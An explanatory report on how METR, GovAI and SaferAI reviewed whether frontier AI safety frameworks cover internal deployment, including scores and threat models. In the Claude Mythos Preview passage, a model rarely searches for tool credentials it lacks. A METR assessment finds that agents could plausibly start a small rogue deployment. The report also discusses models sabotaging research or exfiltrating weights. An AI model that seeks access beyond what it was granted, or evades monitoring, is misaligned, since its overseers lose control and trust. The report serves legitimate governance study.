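# How outside reviewers have assessed internal deployment in AI developers' safety frameworks, 2024 to 2026

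## Safety frameworks, internal deployment and why outsiders review them

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its most capable models. These risks include a model helping someone make a biological weapon or break into critical computer systems. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has the Frontier Safety Framework. Since 2024, researchers, rating organisations and policy analysts have examined these policies, and many have asked whether the rules apply to models that a company uses only internally.

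In most frameworks, the developer promises to apply stated safeguards, such as tighter access, monitoring or stronger security, if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability (a capability threshold). For example, OpenAI classes a model as "High" in biology if it can give someone with a basic technical background real help in creating a known biological threat, and promises to reduce the risk sufficiently before deploying it. METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, quotes this threshold in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which sets extracts from the frameworks side by side. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the general form, in which each risk threshold needs a matching control threshold, and a developer that cannot meet the control threshold should pause until it can.

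METR introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and the first developer adopted one that year. They became a general expectation at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, where sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories listed in the UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), include Amazon, Google, OpenAI, Zhipu.ai in China and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. Each company promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Under the full text, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company committed to name the thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable and explain what it would do if a model reached one. In the extreme case, it would not develop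 or deploy the model.

Four more companies signed later. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the documents, listed six signatories that had published nothing, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, and put IBM and Samsung in a separate category because they had issued papers of a different kind. A few companies already had frameworks before the summit, including OpenAI, which had adopted its own the year before. At the summit, many companies publicly promised to adopt one, and California's SB 53, a 2025 law, has since required large developers to publish theirs.

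### What happens before customers see a model

Internal deployment means making a model available for use only within the organisation that developed it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) distinguishes it from development, when a system is not yet operational. A company has deployed a model once its employees rely on it for real work, even if nobody outside knows it exists. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) also counts in-house versions of products already on sale, if they have greater abilities, wider access or fewer safety filters than the public version.

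Suppose a developer finishes training a new model at the start of March and releases it at the end of April. For about eight weeks before the release, its engineers use the model to write company code. The public version will refuse harmful requests and have content filters, but the engineers may have a "helpful-only" version that complies with any request. They may also let it read the company's private code, change experimental software and start training runs. Customers will use the model through a metered and logged interface, whereas an engineer with the right permissions can rewrite its standing instructions or connect it to other AI systems. Engineers may even use the model to write the code that trains the next one. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) calls such jobs "privileged tasks", which also include generating training data, evaluating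 models and doing safety research.

Until recently, it was hard to establish how closely real companies fit this picture. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the evaluation group Apollo Research, found that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before release. They found little other information of this kind, and they called their own account of how internal safeguards differ speculative. They also quoted the International AI Safety Report, a survey by 96 experts, on how little is publicly known about internal deployments.

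A fuller case came in April 2026, when Anthropic published the system card (a document on one model's abilities, tests and safeguards) for Claude Mythos Preview. Staff had been using an early version since 24 February. Anthropic had let staff use previous models as soon as a version looked ready on tests run during training. This time the jump in ability worried the company enough to keep the model out of its internal coding tools for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen quick assessments. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. The most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored everyday use. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions of the model, and concluded that the model had been trying to finish tasks by unwanted means and had no hidden aim. In milder and very rare cases, the model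 searched the resources it could reach for tool credentials it lacked.

A framework might require only that the developer test a model for dangerous cyber abilities before public release and add safeguards if it crosses the threshold. In the March-to-April example, the company could run that test in the last week of April and still comply, even though the model would already have been inside the company's systems for nearly eight weeks. If the company decided against release, the rule would never apply. This could happen, since Stix and colleagues expect a growing number of advanced systems to stay internal, some of them for as long as they are in use.

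Concentrating on release makes sense for misuse by the public, because customers are numerous and anonymous, while employees are few and work in an environment the company controls. Kwon and Casper note that companies accept weaker safeguards in-house for this reason. The reasoning applies much less to four other risks, the first three of which METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* raised early in 2025. An intruder could steal the model, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are on company servers long before launch. An employee could use a version with few restrictions for private or political ends. People could lose the ability to direct, correct or stop a model that pursues goals nobody gave it, which is more dangerous if the model can alter the systems that train or monitor its successors. Finally, a company could use its best model to speed up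 AI research, so that capabilities advance rapidly while governments and the public know only the older models on the market. Stix and colleagues base their case for the last two risks on scenarios about systems more capable than those of early 2025, so their argument is a forecast.

### Four questions to put to a framework

A reader who wants to know whether a framework deals with all this can ask four things of it.

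1. *Does the framework name internal use?* The Seoul text shows how easily a drafter can leave the point open. The signatories undertook to manage risks "when developing and deploying" their models and to assess them "across the AI lifecycle". They even mentioned security for unreleased weights. Internal use never appears, and a company could read "deploying" as including its own staff or as excluding them.

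2. *What triggers a duty?* It might be public release, the first day of internal use, a capability threshold or simply a date in the calendar. OpenAI combines two of these. For a model at its "High" level the company promises security controls during development and the main safeguards before deployment. For one at the higher "Critical" level it promises safeguards during development as well, "irrespective of deployment plans". For "High" models, then, a great deal hangs on what OpenAI counts as deployment.

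3. *Must the check come before use begins?* A test in the second month tells a developer what risk it has already run. Small qualifiers matter here. Anthropic's 24-hour review came before *widespread* internal use, and a small testing group had the model in the meantime. Somebody has to handle a model in order to test it, so an exception of that sort is hard to avoid, but a framework ought to put a limit on the size of the group.

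4. *Who decides, and who is told?* At Anthropic, research leadership reviewed the team's findings before lifting the block, and the public read about it weeks later. Another company might leave the decision to a product manager and tell nobody. With a released model, users, independent researchers and journalists notice problems whatever the company would prefer. With an internal one, as Kwon and Casper stress, outsiders learn what the company chooses to disclose. They contrast this with nuclear power in the United States, where government inspectors work on site with live access to monitoring data.

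The answer to any of these questions can be unsatisfactory because of omission or vague wording. As an example of omission, suppose a company writes, "Before we release a model to customers, we will test whether it can carry out cyberattacks." The promise is precise, and an outsider could in principle check whether the company kept it, but it doesn't cover use by staff. As an example of vague wording, suppose a second company writes, "We may consider additional testing of models in internal use, as appropriate." This mentions internal use, but the wording is discretionary, so the company could go for years without testing anything and never break its word.

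The two hypothetical companies might behave identically, but a reviewer who only searched each framework for the phrase "internal use" would give credit to the second and none to the first. This is one reason reviews of the same frameworks can disagree. To fix its framework, the first company has to write a new rule, while the second has to replace "may" with "will" and specify when the duty begins.

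Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to decisions as serious as pausing development. They accept that this flexibility may be practical while the technology is so uncertain, but it leaves outsiders unable to predict what a company will do or to tell afterwards whether it did what it promised. The Seoul commitments also use this kind of wording. They call on companies to assess risks before deploying a model, without qualification, but before and during training only "as appropriate". If a company takes "deploying" to mean public release, its only firm duty is to assess risks before that release, and any earlier assessment is at its discretion.

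### Kinds of review

Outsiders study frameworks partly because they have little else to study about how companies use AI internally. Stelling and colleagues give further reasons. When one company commits to a measure, its rivals find it harder to call that measure impractical. Companies that care what recruits and regulators think of them tend to respond to public grades. Lawmakers have also begun to build on the frameworks, so it matters what the frameworks oblige a company to do.

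Some reviews describe what frameworks contain without grading them, while others score them against stated criteria. METR's *Common Elements* is descriptive. It lists features such as capability thresholds or conditions for halting development, records which of the twelve companies include each one, and quotes the relevant passages. Readers can see which features are missing but have to judge for themselves how substantial the quoted passages are. Scored assessments make that judgment for them. Stelling and colleagues also scored twelve frameworks, using 65 criteria, and published a reason for each of the 780 scores. Scores let readers rank companies and track them over time, but they depend on which criteria the reviewers chose and how they weighted them. A single total can also hide the fact that a framework doesn't address internal use if it scores well on other criteria.

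Reviewers also differ in what they examine. Both of these works review published documents, so anyone with those documents can repeat them. But a company may do less or more than it has written, which Stelling and colleagues list as a limitation of their work. For example, readers learned what Anthropic's 24-hour check involved, and what it missed, from a system card for one model.

A review of practice examines what companies actually do, and it needs their cooperation because frameworks alone don't show this. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR assessed the risk of a "rogue deployment", a set of AI agents that runs on its own without human knowledge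 or permission. It concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make it highly robust against security and monitoring.

The companies had no right to approve METR's public report, an improvement on earlier arrangements. They could, however, redact non-public information about themselves, and METR flagged a redaction only where it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also acknowledged that its need for good working relations with the companies had influenced the design of the exercise and some of its judgments. Any participant could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the use of its non-public information, so readers might not have learned about a company that had something to hide.

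## METR's comparisons of what the frameworks say

METR published the first edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* on 29 August 2024, three months after the Seoul summit. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published detailed frameworks by then, so the comparison covered those three. After an update in November, METR extended it to twelve frameworks in March 2025. The latest edition, which METR dates to 9 December 2025, covers the same twelve companies but uses newer versions of several of their frameworks.

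For the first edition, METR identified eight "elements" that the three frameworks had in common: the threats covered, security for model weights, safeguards on deployment, conditions for halting development and deployment, full elicitation of a model's abilities, the timing of tests, accountability, and updates to the policy. (Full elicitation means working hard to bring out what a model can do, for example by training it not to refuse, so that testers don't underestimate its abilities.) METR defines each element, gives background on why it matters, and quotes each company, with page numbers.

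In March 2025 METR began counting halting development and halting deployment as separate elements, which brought the total to nine, and added a table showing which elements each framework contains. In December METR set passages from the companies' frameworks beside matching ones from California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign.

### No element for internal use

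None of the editions treats internal deployment as an element, probably because of how METR built its list. METR took the elements from the three frameworks available in 2024, then checked whether nine later frameworks had the same components. A topic the first three companies had mentioned only in passing was unlikely to make the list. METR did regard internal use as important, since it published an essay on the subject two months before the March 2025 edition.

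Readers therefore have to look for internal use under other headings. The table below gives the December 2025 counts and lists where the quoted company passages cover use or access by a developer's own staff.

| Element | Frameworks (of 12) | Where staff use or access comes up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind define AI research thresholds partly by the work of their own researchers |
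| Model weight security | 11 | Cohere, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and others limit which staff can reach the weights |
| Deployment safeguards | 12 | Google DeepMind, Magic; OpenAI for "Critical" models |
| Halting deployment | 9 | Anthropic, indirectly |
| Halting development | 8 | None |
| Capability elicitation | 7 | None |
| Timing of evaluations | 9 | OpenAI |
| Accountability | 12 | None |
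| Updating the policy | 12 | None |

OpenAI's framework addresses internal deployment most directly, in its section on when evaluations happen. Its list of covered deployments includes agentic systems (AI that carries out tasks by itself), among them "significant agents deployed only internally", if they substantially advance the frontier of capability. OpenAI decides which agents are significant and which advances are substantial. The rule might not cover a model that staff use only as a chatbot.

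Google DeepMind's deployment rules depend on the type of risk. If a model reaches a threshold for misuse, such as help with cyberattacks, a governance body must approve a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk is acceptable) before any external deployment. If the model reaches a threshold for machine-learning research, the body must also give this approval before "large scale internal deployments". The distinction makes some sense, because acceleration of AI research comes largely from use by a company's own researchers. But the misuse rule doesn't cover an employee who uses an unreleased model for hacking, and the quoted rule doesn't give a number for "large scale".

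Other companies are vaguer or narrower. Magic says that automated detection of misuse "may also apply for internal usage", which doesn't commit it to anything. G42 describes its deployment safeguards as measures for products deployed externally, which clearly excludes use by its own staff.

Eleven of the twelve frameworks cover security for model weights, but restricting access to the weights is different from restricting use of the model. For models at its "High" risk level, Meta limits access to a core research team. Microsoft restricts the weights of its most capable models to core research, safety and security staff, and Anthropic includes its own employees among the people who might steal weights. A company could satisfy all these rules while giving the model to every employee, because an engineer who sends requests through an internal coding tool does not need access to the weights.

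The passages on halting development have a similar gap, because a company can stop training a model and still let its staff keep using the existing copy. Anthropic comes closest to ruling this out. If it couldn't adequately secure a model even with interim measures, it would delete the weights, which would also end internal use.

The thresholds for AI research raise a timing problem. Google DeepMind's acceleration threshold applies to a model that "has been used to accelerate AI development", making progress substantially faster than in the past. The company can confirm this only after researchers have used the model. Unless it acts on a forecast, its approval rule for large internal deployments could take effect after the deployment it was meant to cover.

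The clearest language on internal use in the December edition comes from California's SB 53. The law requires a large developer's framework to describe how the developer reviews its safeguards when deciding to "deploy a frontier model or use it extensively internally". The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets.

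### A comparison without grades

METR describes the comparison as "descriptive, not prescriptive" and says it doesn't represent METR's recommendations. In *Published company policies*, its index of the documents, METR also declines to endorse them and hopes that access will encourage comparison and critique. METR doesn't explain at length why it doesn't grade the frameworks. One plausible reason is that there is no agreed scale, since METR notes that nobody has settled what level of risk is acceptable.

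METR's own position may also matter. It introduced the idea of safety frameworks and offers to help developers who are considering one. METR's *Featured Research* labels its listed evaluations of OpenAI and Anthropic models as partnerships, whereas METR evaluated DeepSeek's models without company involvement. If METR graded the frameworks, it would be grading its partners on an idea it introduced. There is no sign that METR's position affected which passages it quoted, but that position is still a reason to want grades from others too.

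The comparison doesn't grade the frameworks, but it shows whether a topic is present, how each company words it and how widely it has spread. The editions also show some changes over time. In 2024 METR quoted a Google DeepMind list of illustrative safeguards that included automated monitoring and logging of large-scale internal deployments. By December 2025 the company required approval before some of those deployments. Anthropic listed "internal usage controls" in 2024 among the measures for its next safety level, but the phrase is missing from the passage METR quotes from the later version.

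The counts are a less reliable guide to change. Between March and December 2025, the number of frameworks with deployment safeguards rose from eleven to twelve, those with conditions for halting deployment from eight to nine, those with conditions for halting development from seven to eight, and those with accountability measures from ten to twelve. But the framework added for deployment safeguards is Cohere's, and in December METR was still quoting the version that Cohere described as its first published one. METR also added Meta to its count for evaluation timing while still quoting the "first iteration" of Meta's framework. In both cases METR seems to have changed its reading of the same text. The total for evaluation timing stayed at nine because METR dropped xAI when it added Meta.

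Even a yes-or-no entry takes judgement, because METR defines each element in a sentence or two but doesn't give a rule for borderline passages.

An entry in METR's table doesn't mean that a measure is adequate. METR credits NVIDIA with conditions for halting development because the company refers to "mechanisms to pause development when necessary". Anthropic gets the same credit for a much more detailed rule, under which it monitors a model's abilities during training and pauses training if they match those of a model whose required security isn't yet in place. METR counts xAI as having conditions for halting deployment partly because the company requires a model to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. The quotations show how much these commitments differ, but METR treats them alike in the table.

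The comparison can't show whether companies comply with the law either, because METR is comparing only texts. METR warns that a gap between a framework and a legal requirement needn't mean a breach, since the company may have separate paperwork, the law may not apply to it, or METR may have overlooked a passage. That last possibility is especially important for internal use, because METR wasn't collecting passages on the subject and shortened many of those it quoted. The table above may therefore not include every mention. The texts also go out of date. The December edition uses version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but METR's index now lists version 3.1.

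### The case against relying on tests before release

In January 2025, METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that testing a model before public release is an inadequate basis for managing its risks. METR included its own past work among the efforts that had concentrated on such tests, along with the frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

METR's central premise is that a powerful model can endanger the public even when a company merely possesses it or uses it in-house. Manufacturers crash-test cars, check toys for choking hazards and run clinical trials of medical devices before selling them, because the main danger is to the consumer. METR argues that the same approach would suit AI if most of the danger came from malicious customers or mass adoption. It instead compares powerful models to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, for which society requires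 strong security long before deployment.

METR says that theft, misuse by employees and models that pursue unintended goals can all do harm before a release test takes place. It thinks a model with unintended goals might sabotage research or copy its weights out of the company's systems, perhaps even during training. Theft is the hardest of these risks to address through release decisions. A company can end the risks from customers or staff using a model by withdrawing their access, but a thief can take the weights for as long as they exist. Training is therefore harder to reverse than deployment, and METR wants security in place before a company develops a more powerful model.

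METR also makes an argument about consent. It says that companies developing models in secret put the public at risk without its knowledge, and that the public deserves to know what they are doing about that risk. METR gives the example of an unfiltered image generator that can produce photorealistic pictures of arbitrary scenes. People who know that such a system exists can be suitably sceptical of images, which makes them harder to fool. The objection to a few individuals deciding in secret how to use very powerful AI is a value judgement, and it would stand even if no accident ever happened.

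METR asks developers to forecast what their next models will be able to do, and to avoid developing any that their safeguards can't handle. It considers testing before release probably necessary but insufficient, and wants developers to test earlier as well, "at a minimum" before widespread internal use. It also asks them to secure model weights, monitor internal use and work on ways to control misaligned agents. It wants them to publish how they decide whether to scale up, how they disclose dangerous capabilities and how they reduce the risks of internal use, and to give whistleblowers much stronger protection. Stix and colleagues made more detailed recommendations later that year.

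### How well the argument holds up

The point about timing is hard to dispute, because a check can't prevent harm that has already happened. But METR overstates it in saying that release tests do "nothing" to catch models misbehaving in-house. If a test in the eighth week reveals a dangerous ability, the company has gone eight weeks without that protection, but it can still use the result to decide how to treat the copy its staff have been using and what to expect of the next model.

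The size of the danger is more open to question. METR cites no incident in the essay and doesn't estimate how likely any of the three harms is. The comparison with pathogens and nuclear technology holds only for sufficiently dangerous models, and METR makes it for AI that could potentially automate AI research or build advanced bioweapons. A reader in January 2025 could have accepted the reasoning and still thought such models were some way off. The incidents during internal use of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 make the premise less hypothetical, although Anthropic found no hidden aim behind them.

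Early checks could slow research. Thorough testing is expensive, particularly if testers must fine-tune the model and give it good tools to see what it can do, and METR doesn't estimate the cost. However, several companies already use a quick assessment to decide whether a full one is necessary. Microsoft runs a "leading indicator assessment", and Anthropic and G42 also begin with preliminary tests. Anthropic's 24-hour check on Claude Mythos Preview suggests that a limited check needn't take long, but it missed the most worrying behaviour, so the case supports METR's request for monitoring at least as much as its request for earlier tests.

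The objection about speed also weakens as models improve. Waiting sets a company back most when a new model would greatly accelerate its research, but according to METR, that is also when unchecked internal use is most dangerous. If the model would barely help the researchers, a day's delay would hardly slow their work.

Another objection is that models in training change constantly, so a test result may describe a version that no longer exists a week later. This makes testing during training difficult, but it is less of a problem for internal use, because staff work with a particular version that the company can test first. Several developers also have ways to decide when a model has changed enough to need new tests. METR quotes Anthropic's rule, which calls for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" (roughly, training computation adjusted for better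 methods) or after six months of accumulated improvements. Naver aims to evaluate its systems every quarter, and sooner if performance increases sixfold. OpenAI says it will choose a suitable checkpoint, or saved version, during development if it expects the model could pose a severe risk before external deployment.

Most of these triggers depend on a model's abilities or the calendar, so they miss some changes that matter inside a company. For example, if engineers give an existing model permission to change the code that trains its successor, it can do much more damage even though its abilities haven't changed. The EU Code of Practice accounts for this better because the triggers it suggests for lighter evaluations include changes in user access and in "affordances", meaning what the model is in a position to do.

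METR acknowledges that keeping a model's existence or abilities secret gives some protection against thieves, who may not know what there is to steal. It therefore asks companies to disclose their policies but not everything about their models. That is a reasonable compromise, but outsiders still couldn't tell from a published policy whether the company was following it. Whistleblower protections would help only if an employee noticed a breach and was willing to report it, which is presumably why METR also calls for scrutiny by independent experts.

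METR's minimum is that developers test for dangerous capabilities, across all the risks their framework covers, before widespread internal use. None of the passages in its December 2025 comparison clearly meets this. Google DeepMind comes close for machine-learning research, and OpenAI comes close for some agents. Microsoft's text may go further than either, although the quoted passage on testing doesn't mention staff. It requires the leading indicator assessment during pre-training (the first and longest stage of training), again when pre-training is complete, and before deployment. In practice, that should produce at least a preliminary result before many employees have the model, but Microsoft doesn't say employees must wait for it.

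## GovAI's grading rubric and SaferAI's 65 criteria

METR quotes companies' frameworks and leaves readers to judge them, but two other groups have developed ways to grade them. Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) proposed a grading rubric in September 2024 but didn't grade any frameworks with it. SaferAI, a non-profit based in France, published its first ratings of AI companies the following month and has since scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. Neither scheme has an item on internal deployment, so a framework can score well under either without including a rule on it.

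### GovAI's rubric

When Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) wrote *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic had published a framework. They hoped public grades would push companies to compete on safety. They also thought regulators might one day have to judge these documents and would need practice. Their rubric has seven criteria, with 21 indicators to help graders apply them.

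| Criterion | What the grader judges | Indicators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Credibility | How likely the framework, if followed, is to keep risks acceptable | Causal pathways, empirical evidence, expert opinion |
| Robustness | Whether it allows for uncertainty | Safety margins, redundancies, stress testing, revisions |
| Feasibility | How hard the commitments are to meet | Difficulty, competence, resources |
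| Compliance | How likely the company is to keep them | Ownership, incentives, monitoring, oversight |
| Empowerment | Whether the responsible staff are able to do the work | Access to resources, autonomy |
| Transparency | Whether outsiders can understand the commitments and the reasons for them | Clarity, comprehensiveness, rationales |
| External scrutiny | Whether third parties examine the framework | Expert review, implementation audits |

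The grader grades the framework from A to F on each criterion, based on how fully it meets the criterion, how much room it leaves for improvement and whether the company's effort matches the stakes. A C means that the effort falls just short of what the stakes require.

Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways to collect grades. An organiser could survey independent experts, ideally more than twenty. It could also run a Delphi study, in which experts submit grades, read anonymised summaries of one another's reasons, discuss them at a workshop and can then revise their grades. Or a company could admit auditors, who would see confidential material and interview staff. An audit costs the most, but it suits several criteria best, because a grader can't learn from a published framework whether the safety team has enough money or whether the product team can overrule it.

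None of the 21 indicators mentions internal use, so the grade of a framework that ignores it depends on who is grading. The hypothetical company from earlier promises to test a model for cyberattack abilities before releasing it to customers. That promise is clear, which helps the company's transparency grade. For credibility, the grader has to look for a causal pathway from the company's measures to an acceptable level of risk. A grader who worries about theft or loss of control will notice that no measure applies in the weeks before release and might give a D, while one who thinks mainly of malicious customers might give the same text a B.

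The second hypothetical company, which "may consider" testing models in internal use, would lose marks for transparency. Alaga and colleagues want companies to use terms precise enough that two readers would understand a promise the same way. By that standard, a framework that doesn't specify whether "deploying" includes use by staff should lose marks too. A company with early checks might score better on robustness, because one example of a safety margin is putting safeguards in place before they become necessary.

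All of this depends on graders thinking of internal use themselves. Alaga and colleagues recommend grading the seven criteria, because grading every indicator would often take too long. A survey would then produce an average credibility grade, and a disagreement about internal use would appear only in the graders' written reasons, if the organiser asked for them.

"A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks" acknowledges that its criteria are probably incomplete and hard to measure objectively, and that few people have the expertise to apply them. It gives no sample commitments, so a company with a poor grade would know what to improve but not how. It also advises against a single overall grade, because an average could hide a serious weakness. A framework with an F for credibility and robustness would be poor even if it got an A for everything else.

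For graders who still want a total, GovAI's paper suggests multiplying the scores for three groups of criteria: effectiveness (the first two in the table), adherence (the next three) and assurance (the last two). A framework that scores 0.1 for effectiveness and 0.9 for each of the other groups has an average of 0.63, which is higher than that of a framework with 0.6 throughout. Multiplying reverses the order, giving the first framework 0.08 and the second 0.22. The suggested formula also gives each group a weight, but the weights don't affect the ranking because they scale every total by the same factor. To make one group count for more, a grader would have to use the weights as exponents.

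### SaferAI's method

SaferAI first rated companies on a scale from 0 to 5. TIME reported that xAI scored zero, the lowest of the six companies in those first ratings, and that SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, saw the ratings as filling a gap until governments made their own assessments. In *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, SaferAI counted only a grade above 4 as strong risk management and found every company still far from it.

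The current method is much more detailed. Stelling and colleagues, who carried out the work at SaferAI, took their 65 criteria from a risk management scheme that adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They divide the criteria among four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

- *Risk identification* covers the dangers a company tracks, how it looks for unknown ones, and whether it works out step by step how a model could cause harm.
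- *Risk analysis and evaluation* covers how much risk the company will accept, and the thresholds at which it must have safeguards in place or stop.
- *Risk treatment* covers the safeguards themselves, the evidence that they work, and continued monitoring.
- *Risk governance* covers who decides, who can challenge the decision, and what the company tells outsiders.

For each criterion, a framework gets 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. Zero means that the company doesn't mention the matter, 10% that it barely acknowledges it, and 50% that it gives decent information but leaves important gaps. The steps are smaller at the ends because SaferAI thinks the difference between no mention and a bare mention needs more precision than differences in the middle. SaferAI then takes weighted averages of the criteria, up to the total. In a few places, a company can earn the same mark in another way. For example,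 a strong process for outside verification of safeguards can replace a lower mark for the company's own description and evidence.

SaferAI grades only the text of a framework. Its first ratings drew on all public documents, including system cards and research papers, but its current method excludes these. It regards a framework as a continuing commitment, whereas a system card may describe something a company did once. It also wanted to avoid favouring large companies that publish a lot. Anthropic's 24-hour check on Claude Mythos Preview would therefore earn no credit unless Anthropic also wrote such a check into its policy.

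SaferAI gives lower marks for discretionary wording, so "we may consider" scores below "we will". It reasons that frameworks exist partly so that people can examine a company's plans before a risk arrives, which they can't do if the company hasn't settled on a plan. When xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places in August 2025, SaferAI lowered the company's marks for outside verification, escalation and information sharing. This was one of several cases in which SaferAI found that commitments had weakened.

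SaferAI has no fixed deduction for hedging, however, and its scores can look uneven. It gives OpenAI and xAI 50% each for their commitments to stop development when safeguards fall short, though it calls xAI's heavily hedged. OpenAI says it will halt further development at its "Critical" level, while xAI says it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". Part of the explanation is that OpenAI's commitment has a different fault, since it doesn't cover withdrawing a model already in use. Still, a reader who saw only the scores would think the two commitments were equally firm.

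### The results

The table shows four of the twelve companies' scores from the latest version of the paper, along with the median and what SaferAI calls the peer ceiling.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Cohere | Median of 12 | Peer ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk identification | 26% | 32% | 22% | 7% | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 21% | 28% | 21% | 5% | 17% | 39% |
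| Risk treatment | 41% | 38% | 27% | 12% | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 49% | 35% | 12% | 7% | 20% | 75% |
| **Total** | **34%** | **33%** | **20%** | **8%** | **18%** | **54%** |

G42 came third with 24% and Meta fourth with 21%. SaferAI graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, and the August 2025 version of xAI's framework. Anthropic released version 3 of its policy in February 2026, after the assessment had closed, so its 34% score applies to a version it has since replaced.

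SaferAI deliberately used an aspirational benchmark taken from industries that have had decades to develop their methods, so a score of 34% shouldn't be read as a failing exam mark. SaferAI says low scores may be natural in a field this young. It introduced the peer ceiling partly to show what is possible now. To calculate it, SaferAI takes the best mark that any of the twelve companies earned on each criterion, then combines these marks using the usual weights. A company that adopted the best existing text on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

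The peer ceiling is useful against the claim that stronger commitments are impractical, since some company has already made each one. It is less useful for forecasting what one company could do. Sixteen of the 65 top marks belong to companies outside the five that SaferAI considers the frontier leaders (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). SaferAI suggests that the leaders may have something to learn from the others, or that companies with less capable models may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because nobody expects them to act on those promises soon.

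SaferAI doesn't grade companies on internal use, so a company could reach the peer ceiling of 54% and still have no rule about what its staff may do with an unreleased model.

### Where internal use comes into the marks

None of SaferAI's 65 criteria covers a company's own use of its models. One criterion covers an internal search for unknown risks and another covers an internal audit function, but "internal" there refers to who carries out the check. SaferAI notes that SB 53 requires frameworks to cover internal deployments, but it derived its criteria from an earlier scheme and didn't add one for this.

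Passages that bear on internal use therefore earn marks under other headings. These are the clearest cases in SaferAI's discussion of the results:

| Company | Passage | What SaferAI was marking | Mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | It stress-tests safeguards for models it isn't considering for external release | Evidence that safeguards against misuse are sufficient | 25% |
| Meta | Only a small number of experts may have access to a model at its "Critical" level | Security required at each capability threshold | 75% |
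| Google DeepMind | It considers its own progress in speeding up AI research when it assesses risk | Monitoring of risk factors beyond the model's abilities | 50% |
| OpenAI | It sets a threshold for AI self-improvement by how fast new model generations arrive | Numerical capability thresholds | 25% |
| Anthropic | Staff can anonymously report breaches of the policy | Willingness to let staff speak up | 90% |

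Some of these would matter a great deal inside a company. Limiting who can use a model makes employee misuse less likely, and an anonymous channel might be the only way anyone learns of a breach. But adding the five marks together wouldn't give a score for internal use, because SaferAI gave each of them for something else.

A company can also earn a good mark for a passage that doesn't cover use by its own staff. Anthropic's standard for safeguards against misuse at ASL-3 (the third of its AI Safety Levels) concerns what people can get from "generally accessible systems", which excludes unreleased models. Anthropic still scores 50% for this standard, the second-highest mark on that criterion. SaferAI deducts marks because Anthropic has no equivalent standard for the next level up, but doesn't object to the exclusion of unreleased models. G42 is a clearer example because its deployment safeguards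 are only for external products. SaferAI gives it 50% for how precisely it defines those safeguards, and no company scores higher. Magic, which does mention internal usage, gets 25%.

OpenAI's promise to evaluate significant agents that it deploys only internally shows the opposite problem. The promise is more relevant to internal use than Naver's testing schedule, but OpenAI scores zero on SaferAI's nearest criterion, evaluation frequency, while Naver scores 90%. To score well, a company has to repeat its tests at fixed intervals and as training computation grows. Anthropic does both and scores 100%, and Naver's schedule is similar. OpenAI's rule specifies which deployments require a test but sets no regular schedule.

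SaferAI's categories of safeguards help explain the gap. *Containment measures* keep unauthorised people from getting hold of a model and keep the model from copying itself out. *Deployment measures*, such as content filters and customer identity checks, limit misuse of a system in operation. *Assurance processes* are meant to provide evidence that a model with dangerous abilities won't cause harm by itself. An engineer with permission to use a new model for AI research is neither an intruder nor a customer, so if the model behaves exactly as instructed and simply makes research much faster, none of these measures clearly applies. Stix and colleagues worry about this kind of rapid, hidden progress.

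Assurance processes are the most relevant of the three to loss of control, and the frameworks score lowest on them. The median mark is 6%, and nine of the twelve companies score 10% or less. OpenAI leads with 30% because it lists properties it would want to demonstrate, such as a model's inability to carry out tasks autonomously. Google DeepMind says it is researching the problem. These marks count against companies on a risk that begins before release, but they measure whether a company has a method for showing that a model is safe. A company could have an excellent method and apply it only just before launch.

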